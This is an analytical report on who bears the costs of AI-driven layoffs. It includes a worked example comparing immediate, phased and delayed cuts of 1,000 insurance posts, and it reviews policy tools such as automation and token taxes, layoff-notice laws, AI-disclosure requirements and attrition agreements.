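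Layoffs also cost money up front. Monday.com, an Israeli software company, expects to pay $45 million to $55 million to lay off just over 600 people, or roughly $75,000 to $90,000 each, Сизов reports. The insurer saves $53,000 a year per post, so it would need about a year and a half to recover a cost that size. About half of the HR staff in one survey had begun rehiring within six months, long before such savings would have covered the cost of the layoffs.

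Ma concludes that layoffs have a further cost that doesn't appear in company accounts, because they turn staff against the tools that were supposed to raise productivity. He and his colleagues found that employees' Glassdoor reviews are much more negative when they mention AI, and that firms whose staff dislike AI tend to be less productive. His conclusion is plausible, but people at badly run firms may be negative about everything, including AI.

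### Customers

Customers gain if automation lowers prices, which depends mainly on competition. If only one insurer has the software, its rivals' costs still determine premiums, and it can keep the savings. Once every insurer has it, each can cut premiums to win customers, and the savings gradually pass to policyholders. There is still no evidence on how much AI job cuts have lowered prices. Travelers expects its savings to improve its loss ratio, which suggests its owners will keep at least part of them for now.

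Even if the insurer passed on all its savings, each customer would hardly notice. Suppose its 1,000 adjusters settle a million claims a year and one policyholder in ten makes a claim. Spreading the $21.2 million over ten million policies would cut each premium by $2.12 a year. If the software mishandles 3 percent of the 400,000 claims it takes over, 12,000 customers have to fight for their money or wait longer. The average customer could gain slightly while a small group loses much more than $2.

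Customers who can easily leave have more influence. Clifford reports that Klarna's chief executive, Siemiatkowski, explained the company's return to hiring service staff by saying customers must always be able to reach a person. A Klarna shopper can pay some other way next time, but an insurance policyholder usually learns how well the insurer handles claims only after an accident.

### Taxpayers

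A worker who earns less also pays less tax. If a quarter of her pay goes in tax, a layoff that lowers her earnings by $84,000 over 20 years costs the government $21,000. Taxpayers bear that part of her loss, so adding the two figures would count it twice. Unemployment benefits also shift part of her loss to the public.

Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg (2017), in *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs*, followed people in Germany who lost their jobs when large plants cut at least 500 posts. Just after the layoff, about 30 percent were unemployed. Four years later, only about 3 percent were, but 33 percent no longer had a job covered by social security. Some of these had become self-employed or joined the civil service, but many were over 50 and had probably retired. Unemployment benefits lasted 6 to 32 months, so by then the cost had moved from the unemployment fund to pensions and the workers.

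In the United States, people who leave work for good often go onto disability benefits. Paying a 50-year-old $19,000 a year until she turns 67 costs taxpayers about $214,000 in present value at a 5 percent discount rate, as much as the tax lost on ten ordinary layoffs. A small number of permanent exits can therefore make up much of the public cost. On Levy Yeyati's fast path, about 180 more of every 1,000 displaced workers leave the labor force for good than on his slow one. If half of those 180 drew disability benefits at this rate, taxpayers would pay another $19 million for every 1,000 displaced workers.

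But the government also collects tax on the firm's extra profits. If the software saves a lot of money and most displaced workers find other jobs, taxpayers can gain overall.

### Towns

When a large employer cuts jobs, other local firms may lose customers, suppliers and skilled workers. Gathmann and her colleagues compared German districts that had a mass layoff between 1981 and 2004 with districts that had a similar mix of industries but no such layoff. The plants that cut jobs had 8,123 workers on average and paid 27 percent more than the average local plant. A typical layoff removed about 1,700 jobs, or 1.9 percent of the district's employment.

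Four years later, the district had lost 3.7 percent of its jobs compared with similar districts, almost double the original cut. Employment at other local firms was down by 1.4 percent. Those firms did not begin to shrink until a year after the layoff, which suggests that the layoff caused their losses, because a general local slump would probably have hit them at the same time as the layoff.

Firms in the same broad industry as the big plant had the largest losses, shrinking by 5 percent. Shops, restaurants and other local services shrank by 1.4 percent. From this, Gathmann and colleagues calculate that each job lost at the plant led to the loss of another 0.4 jobs in local services.

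The layoff hurt a district's workers less than the district itself. Workers under 50 were almost as likely to have a job as they would have been without the layoff, because many found work elsewhere. Workers over 50 seldom moved, and after four years they were 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job. Gathmann and colleagues' 2020 article also finds that districts lost many more jobs than the original layoff removed, though its figures may differ from those in the 2017 draft.

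These results apply to very large employers. A thousand jobs would be 1.9 percent of the total in a district with about 53,000, but would hardly matter in Munich or Chicago. Two earlier studies of smaller closures found no effect on other firms, but *Localised Employment Spillovers* (Laws 2020) found lasting job losses at nearby firms in Britain. The effect halved with roughly every kilometer of distance, so closing a claims center may hurt the café across the street while the rest of the town notices little. If the adjusters already work from home, the café may have lost their business years before the closure.

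Attrition protects a town less than it protects workers. Nobody loses a job when the insurer leaves a vacancy unfilled, but the town still has one fewer job. It does get more time to attract other employers, and staff who retire there keep spending their pensions locally.

### Children

Some of the cost may fall on the next generation. *The Intergenerational Effects of Worker Displacement* (Oreopoulos, Page and Stevens, 2008) followed more than 39,000 Canadian fathers and sons from 1978 to 1999. Sons whose fathers had lost their jobs when a firm closed earned about 9 percent less a year as adults than similar sons whose fathers had not. They were also more likely to draw unemployment insurance and social assistance. Sons from the poorest families accounted for the result.

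A much larger American study is more reassuring. *Parental Job Loss and Children's Long-Term Outcomes* (Hilger, 2016) used tax records to examine 7 million layoffs of fathers whose children were between 12 and 29. The layoffs cut family income sharply but only slightly reduced the children's chances of going to college, the quality of their colleges and their early earnings.

The two findings can both be right if a layoff does lasting harm mainly to children whose families have little to fall back on. *The Kids Aren't Alright*, by Britto, Melo and Sampaio, found that a parent's job loss in Brazil made children up to 1.5 percentage points more likely to drop out of school or fall behind, an effect that lasted at least six years. An adjuster's children probably face a smaller risk than a cashier's.

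People who grew up poor also lose their jobs more often. The Chicago Fed reports that workers whose parents were in the bottom fifth of incomes are 27 percent more likely to lose a steady job in a given year than those whose parents were in the top fifth.

### One thousand posts, cut in three ways

The following illustration adds up the main costs for a firm that abolishes 1,000 posts paying $60,000 each. It rests on invented numbers for the firm and on these assumptions:

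- The firm has 2,500 people in such posts. Software can do the work of 800 of them from 2027 and of another 200 from 2030. Each post it replaces saves $35,000 a year, after the cost of the software.
- Someone laid off in a strong labor market loses 1.4 years of pay, or $84,000. In a recession the loss is 2.8 years, or $168,000. For 1,000 people, that makes $84 million or $168 million.
- Someone the firm would have hired but doesn't loses half a year of pay, or $30,000.
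- Taxpayers lose a quarter of any lost earnings and 21 percent of any profit the firm misses. They also pay $10,000 in benefits to each person laid off in good times, and $20,000 in a recession.
- All sums are present values in 2027, at a discount rate of 5 percent.

In the first case, the firm dismisses all 1,000 people at the start of 2027, when jobs are plentiful. It soon finds that it still needs 200 of them and rehires them after six months at their old pay. Each of the 200 has lost $30,000, and each mistaken dismissal has cost the firm $50,000 in mishandled work and recruitment. When better software arrives in 2030, the firm cuts these 200 posts through attrition, so it never hires 200 people who would otherwise have joined. For simplicity, the calculations treat the posts as gone from the start of 2030.

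In the second case, the firm stops hiring in 2027. An assumed 8 percent of its staff leave each year, between the two rates for claims work, 5.5 and 20 percent. After five years 852 people have left, and the firm dismisses the other 148 in a strong labor market.

In the third case, it carries on as before until 2033 and then dismisses all 1,000 people in a recession.

The owners' cost is the profit they miss because the firm replaces posts later than the software allows, plus the cost of any mistakes. The figures are rounded, so they may not add up exactly:

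| Who pays (millions of dollars) | Cut at once in 2027 | Phased over five years | Delayed, then cut in a recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers, after tax and benefits | 45 | 6 | 79 |
| People never hired | 4 | 18 | 0 |
| Taxpayers | 32 | 24 | 81 |
| Owners | 8 | 55 | 132 |
| Total | 88 | 103 | 292 |

The immediate cut has the lowest total cost, but displaced workers bear about half of it. On the phased path, owners bear more than half of the cost, and people who are never hired lose three times as much as those who are dismissed. The two paths are equally good if a dollar lost by a worker or job seeker counts as much as about 1.6 dollars lost by an owner or taxpayer, and the phased path is better if it counts for more.

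Severance pay would shift some of the cost from workers to owners without changing the total. Monday.com's figure of $75,000 to $90,000 per job is close to the $84,000 that a worker loses in the illustration, but its staff probably earn more and the figure may include other expenses.

The earnings-loss figures come from men who had spent at least three years with a fairly large employer, and many of the 1,000 would have less to lose. But earnings fell by about 60 percent in the first year for the wider group in the Chicago Fed's survey, more than they did for those men. If every layoff cost a quarter less than assumed, the three totals would be about $72 million, $100 million and $261 million, in the same order. The totals leave out disability benefits, harm to customers and children, and jobs lost at other local firms because of the closed positions or because displaced workers spend less.

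Other changes do alter the order:

| Change (totals in millions of dollars) | Cut at once | Phased | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 103 | 292 |
| The immediate cut falls in a recession | 156 | 103 | 292 |
| 20 percent of staff leave each year | 88 | 54 | 292 |
| 5.5 percent of staff leave each year | 88 | 132 | 292 |
| Each post saves $15,000 a year | 88 | 63 | 197 |
| The delayed cut falls in a strong labor market | 88 | 103 | 229 |

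The phased path becomes cheapest if the immediate cut falls in a recession, if staff turnover is high, or if each post cut saves less than about $28,000 a year. So-so automation therefore gives little reason to hurry.

Delay is the most expensive path in every row, mainly because the firm misses six years of savings. Displaced workers lose less in earnings from a delayed cut in a strong labor market ($63 million) than from an immediate one ($73 million). Counting everyone, the delayed cut costs less than the immediate one only if the software saves less than about $5,400 a post, and even then the phased path is cheaper.

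A firm that waits too long may also fail. If it closed in the 2033 recession, all 2,500 people would lose their jobs, and their lost earnings would total $313 million instead of $125 million.

The same danger could make phasing worse for workers than an immediate cut. If the phased firm lost so many customers to faster rivals that it closed at the start of 2030, its remaining staff and the people it never hired would lose about $157 million in earnings, compared with $33 million if it survived and $78 million after an immediate cut. The immediate cut would be better for workers only if phasing raised the chance of closure by more than 36 percentage points. A software company with impatient customers might face a risk that large, but an insurer that takes five years to shrink its claims department probably does not.

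## Ways to set the pace of job cuts

A firm that seeks only profit would not cut jobs gradually, because in the illustration with 1,000 jobs, gradual cuts cost its owners $55 million instead of $8 million. Governments and unions can push firms to cut jobs more slowly, but this usually shifts some of the cost onto someone else.

### What an automation tax would tax

The American tax code already affects how much firms automate. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates the effective tax on labor at 25.5 to 33.5 percent. The tax on software and equipment was about 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. An insurer can therefore save tax by replacing an adjuster with software, even if the software is hardly cheaper than the adjuster.

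The three economists would prefer to change the taxes on labor and capital. In their model, taxing labor at about 18 percent and capital at about 27 percent would raise employment by 4 percent and remove any reason to tax automation. If Congress can't make that change, they recommend an extra tax of 10.15 percent on machines that do work for which people are relatively well suited. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15 percent, and employment would rise by 1.14 percent.

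If the insurer's software costs $10 million a year, the tax adds $1 million and the insurer still saves more than $20 million. If the software costs $28 million, the tax takes $2.8 million of a $3.2 million saving, and a few extra mistakes would wipe out the rest. The tax therefore discourages so-so automation but has little effect on valuable automation. It would do little to slow a wave of very profitable job cuts. In the first case, the insurer would keep its adjusters only if the tax rate were above 200 percent.

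A tax that offsets a lopsided tax code has to last until Congress corrects the code. Lehr and Restrepo, and separately Guerreiro and his coauthors, propose taxes that end once displaced workers have moved to other work or retired. A legislature would have to decide which purpose its tax serves before setting an end date.

It would also have to define automation. The same AI system can draft letters for an insurance adjuster in one office and replace her in another. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, head of the think tank American Action Forum, asks, "What counts as one robot?" Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI model processes. The seller would collect it when a customer pays to use the model. No one would have to count robots, but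 an adjuster who uses AI to check a policy would pay the same rate as an insurer that uses it to replace her.

Because the tax applies where the customer buys, an AI company couldn't avoid it by moving its data centers abroad. The insurer could still avoid it by hiring a foreign contractor that settles claims with AI and buys its tokens abroad. It could also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers and buy no tokens.

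### Taxes proposed in 2025 and 2026

Politicians have proposed several such taxes, and none appears to have become law:

| Proposal | What it would tax | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Sanders's "robot tax" | Large companies that replace workers with AI or automation | Sanders announced the plan in October 2025 |
| Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, once, at 50 percent, with shares for the public | Proposed in 2026 |
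| Senator Warren's plan | AI companies, partly on the energy their data centers use | Proposed |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Large AI companies, on the tokens they sell or their AI revenue, whichever is higher | Introduced in the House in August 2026 |
| New York bill A 3719 | Employers that displace workers because of AI | Stalled |
| Mississippi bill HB 1810 | Employers with more than 50 staff, up to $10,000 for each post lost to AI | Stalled |

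The one-time tax that Fortune (2026) describes would take wealth from the owners of three AI companies without making the insurer's next claim more expensive to automate. Mississippi's tax, which MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* covers, would cost the insurer at most $4 million for 400 posts, or about ten weeks of savings. That equals what the adjusters would lose in a year if they all found jobs paying $10,000 less, so the tax would be more useful for compensating them than for slowing job cuts.

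New Jersey legislators have instead proposed a tax credit of up to $750,000 for employers that adopt AI and keep their headcount. For the insurer, that comes to at most $1,875 per post, while cutting the post would save $53,000 a year. The firms most likely to claim the credit are those that never planned to cut anyone, so taxpayers would pay them to keep jobs that were not at risk.

The House bill, by Representatives Casar, Foushee and Jacobs, is the most detailed of the federal plans. The tax would fund public jobs in areas such as housing and child care, and its rate would rise when unemployment does (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). A company that runs an open-weight model to reduce workforce costs would have to pay the tax. This would close one loophole but require tax officials to judge why a company uses its software.

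Supporters say the tax would adjust to the size of the problem. Casar argues that revenue would grow if AI use and layoffs grew together, Common Dreams reports, and the computer scientist Serena Booth adds that the tax would raise little if AI does not replace many people. But revenue would depend on how much AI people use, not on how many lose their jobs. If millions of employees used AI heavily and kept their jobs, the tax would raise a lot of money and discourage AI use that helps workers.

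Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a center-right think tank, would not create a special AI tax yet. He says in CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* that the worst predictions about jobs "haven't really materialized." In Lehr and Restrepo's model, however, the tax has to start early, which is a reason not to wait.

### Notice before a layoff

An employer often knows months ahead that it will cut jobs and has no reason to say so, because people who know they are leaving look for another job and put less effort into their current one. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires American employers with 100 or more staff to give 60 days' notice of layoffs that affect at least 50 people at one site, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). New York requires 90 days'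 notice, starting at 50 staff and 25 layoffs.

Swedish workers get much longer notice. Many collective agreements there give office workers with ten years in the job an extra six months' notice once they are 55. In *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (2024), Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues used layoffs from 2005 to 2016 to compare workers given notice just after their 55th birthday with those given notice just before it.

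The older group received an average of 2.6 months more notice than the younger group, which received 6.7 months. Some employers paid severance in place of notice, so the older group also received about half a month's pay more in severance. They stayed with the old employer 1.3 months longer, spent almost that much less time out of work, and found their next job no later than the younger group. Each extra month of notice raised pay in the new job by 1.7 percent. Extra severance didn't raise pay, and people who received it stayed out of work longer. Cederlöf and colleagues conclude that looking for a job is 12 to 25 percent more effective while a person still has one.

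The productivity of workers under notice fell by about a third, which cost their employers money. Some employers also laid workers off later than they should have, which cost about a third of a month's earnings per worker. The gains were worth 1.2 months of earnings, and the net gain after all costs was about 0.3 months, or about $1,950 for an adjuster earning $78,020 a year. Longer notice therefore shifts part of the loss from workers to owners and slightly reduces the total, which few other measures do.

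These results come from long-serving office workers in their fifties who already had six months' notice. An American worker who gets 60 days' notice may gain more or less from an extra month. The benefit would also shrink if every insurer gave notice at the same time.

Advance notice is easier to give for automation than for most layoffs. A factory that loses its main customer may have no warning, while an insurer that spends a year installing software can tell its staff at the start, at little cost. If the insurer gives 90 days' notice only once the software is ready, it loses $5.2 million in savings. A New Jersey bill would require 90 days' notice when AI displaces 25 or more people, with a penalty of up to $3,000 for each of them, or up to $1.2 million for 400 adjusters. An insurer that had waited would therefore save money by paying the penalty instead of giving notice, unless the workers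 had other claims against it.

Bills in Minnesota and New York would go further by giving displaced workers a 90-day transition period. According to The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), the New York bill would offer them continued work, equivalent wages, or a place in a retraining program. It would also cover firms that cut at least a quarter of total working hours without dismissing anyone.

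### Making firms say whether AI was the reason

Since March 2025, New York's layoff form has had a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation." More than 160 companies had filed notices by May 2026, and none had ticked it. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that still none had by early December. Yet U.S. employers cited AI for 142,393 planned job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 21 percent of the total, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. If AI had played a part in even one in 20 of the New York filings, about eight companies should have ticked the box.

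The form may explain part of the gap. New York didn't change the law behind it, so employers may be unsure whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, and whether AI must be the only cause of the layoff. They also have more to gain from telling investors about AI than from telling a labor department.

Other laws are stricter or will be:

- **California.** Governor Newsom signed SB 951 on September 30, 2026. If AI or other automation caused a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part," the notice must list the jobs and tasks affected and the type of system, and the state will publish a summary every quarter. A June draft, which Thomson Reuters (2026) analyzed, covered only layoffs caused wholly by automation, so an employer could have escaped by naming any second reason. Giella says the law starts in July 2027, but the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) sets no start date.
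- **Connecticut.** Since October 1, 2026, employers that file a federal layoff notice must also say whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI or another technology, reports Paul Hastings, a law firm.
- **New York.** The legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act in 2026, and it was waiting for the governor's signature in late August. Companies would report each year how many people AI displaced and how many posts they left empty because of it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). That release says the act covers firms with more than 50 employees, while MultiState gives 100.
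- **Congress.** The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Warner and Hawley introduced in 2025, would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. House members introduced a version in June 2026. It remains a bill.

Reporting alone doesn't shift costs. It could help a government decide who qualifies for compensation or how high to set a tax, but GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. Counts of jobs and hours, which a payroll office can check, would probably be more reliable than employers' stated reasons for layoffs.

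### Attrition and collective agreements

European unions and works councils, which are elected to represent a company's staff, often negotiate how jobs are cut, as at ERGO and Allianz Partners. Stan reports that a revised European directive will require employers to consult staff before such decisions, with financial penalties for those that don't, while the steps American firms are taking are all voluntary.

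In Sweden, a firm that plans to lay off at least five people at a plant within three months must report the plan to the employment service and negotiate with the unions over who leaves. By law, the people who joined last in each occupation should go first. Agreeing on a list takes about two and a half months on average, and the union often arranges a mix of notice and severance for each person.

These agreements delay savings for owners and also hurt people who have no say in them. Under the Swedish rule, the newest staff leave first, and cutting jobs through attrition means not hiring people who would otherwise have joined.

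American notice laws make attrition even more attractive, because they apply only when a firm lays people off. An early draft of SB 951 would have required employers to report when they permanently stop hiring for an occupation because of AI. Successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show that legislators dropped this requirement, along with a longer notice period and displaced workers' right to bid first for other jobs at the firm. The final law only orders a study of hiring, due by January 2028. A Californian insurer could also lay off 49 people a month, reaching 400 in nine months, without triggering the state's notice rule, though federal law may count several rounds together.

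An agreement could reserve some vacancies for beginners. If the insurer lost 5.5 percent of its claims staff each year and filled a quarter of the vacancies with trainees, it would hire about 133 of them and take 12 years instead of nine to shrink to 600 people. That would cost about $44 million more in wages for work the software could do, or about $330,000 per trainee. A beginner who starts in a bad year loses about half a year's pay on average, so it would be much cheaper to help the trainees find work elsewhere. The insurer may still want some of them, because it will need experienced adjusters in 2040.

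### Rules that tighten when jobs are scarce

Layoffs cost workers more in a slump, so a government could slow job cuts or make them more expensive when unemployment is high. For example, it could charge firms for the extra harm, which for an adjuster is 1.4 years of pay, or about $109,000. The insurer saves $53,000 a year on each job it cuts, so it would postpone the cuts if it expected the slump to end within about two years.

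The charge would be hardest on firms whose sales are falling, and some of them would close and dismiss everyone. Exempting those firms would exempt many of the cuts that happen in recessions. Firms might also hurry to dismiss people as the threshold approached. According to AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026), up to 90 percent of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession, so a rule triggered at 8 percent unemployment would take effect after many of the jobs had gone.

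The national unemployment rate would also barely show a shock to one occupation. If every American insurer dismissed 40 percent of its adjusters on the same day, about 156,000 people would lose their jobs, but the national rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A useful trigger would need figures for each occupation and region.

Tying the rule to retraining would be harder, because officials would need to know how many training places exist, how many people are waiting and how long trainees take to find work afterward. A state could start more simply with its earnings records, which show when a laid-off person is next on a payroll. It could calculate how long recently displaced office workers took to find a job and lengthen the notice period when that time grows. The records are quarterly, which is too slow for a sudden slump but fast enough for a change that takes several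 years.

### The case against rules on pace

Opponents of these rules argue that they protect existing workers and firms at the expense of everyone else. This is true of attrition, the 1960 dock agreement, and last-in, first-out rules. It may also be true of notice, because firms may hire fewer people or offer lower wages when dismissals cost more. Cederlöf and colleagues acknowledge that comparing workers just under and just over 55 can't detect wage changes across the whole market.

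Whether a tax holds back new firms depends on its design. If a new insurer settled every claim with software and an old one settled only 40 percent that way, a token tax would fall more heavily on the new insurer. The old one could then keep its customers without lowering its prices, at policyholders' expense. A tax on each abolished post would not affect the new insurer, which has no posts to abolish. The new insurer could then take customers from the old one, whose adjusters would lose their jobs anyway.

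Reason's *Democrats Are Proposing a 'Robot Tax' To Save Jobs From AI* (2025) argues that nobody taxed the Model T or the cotton gin, and that a robot tax would slow innovation and make American firms less competitive. Acemoglu and colleagues' figures weaken the comparison, because a country that taxes software at 5 percent and labor at 25 percent or more already encourages firms to automate. Cutting the tax on labor would reduce that incentive by making people cheaper to employ, without penalizing firms that buy software, but the government would have to replace the lost revenue.
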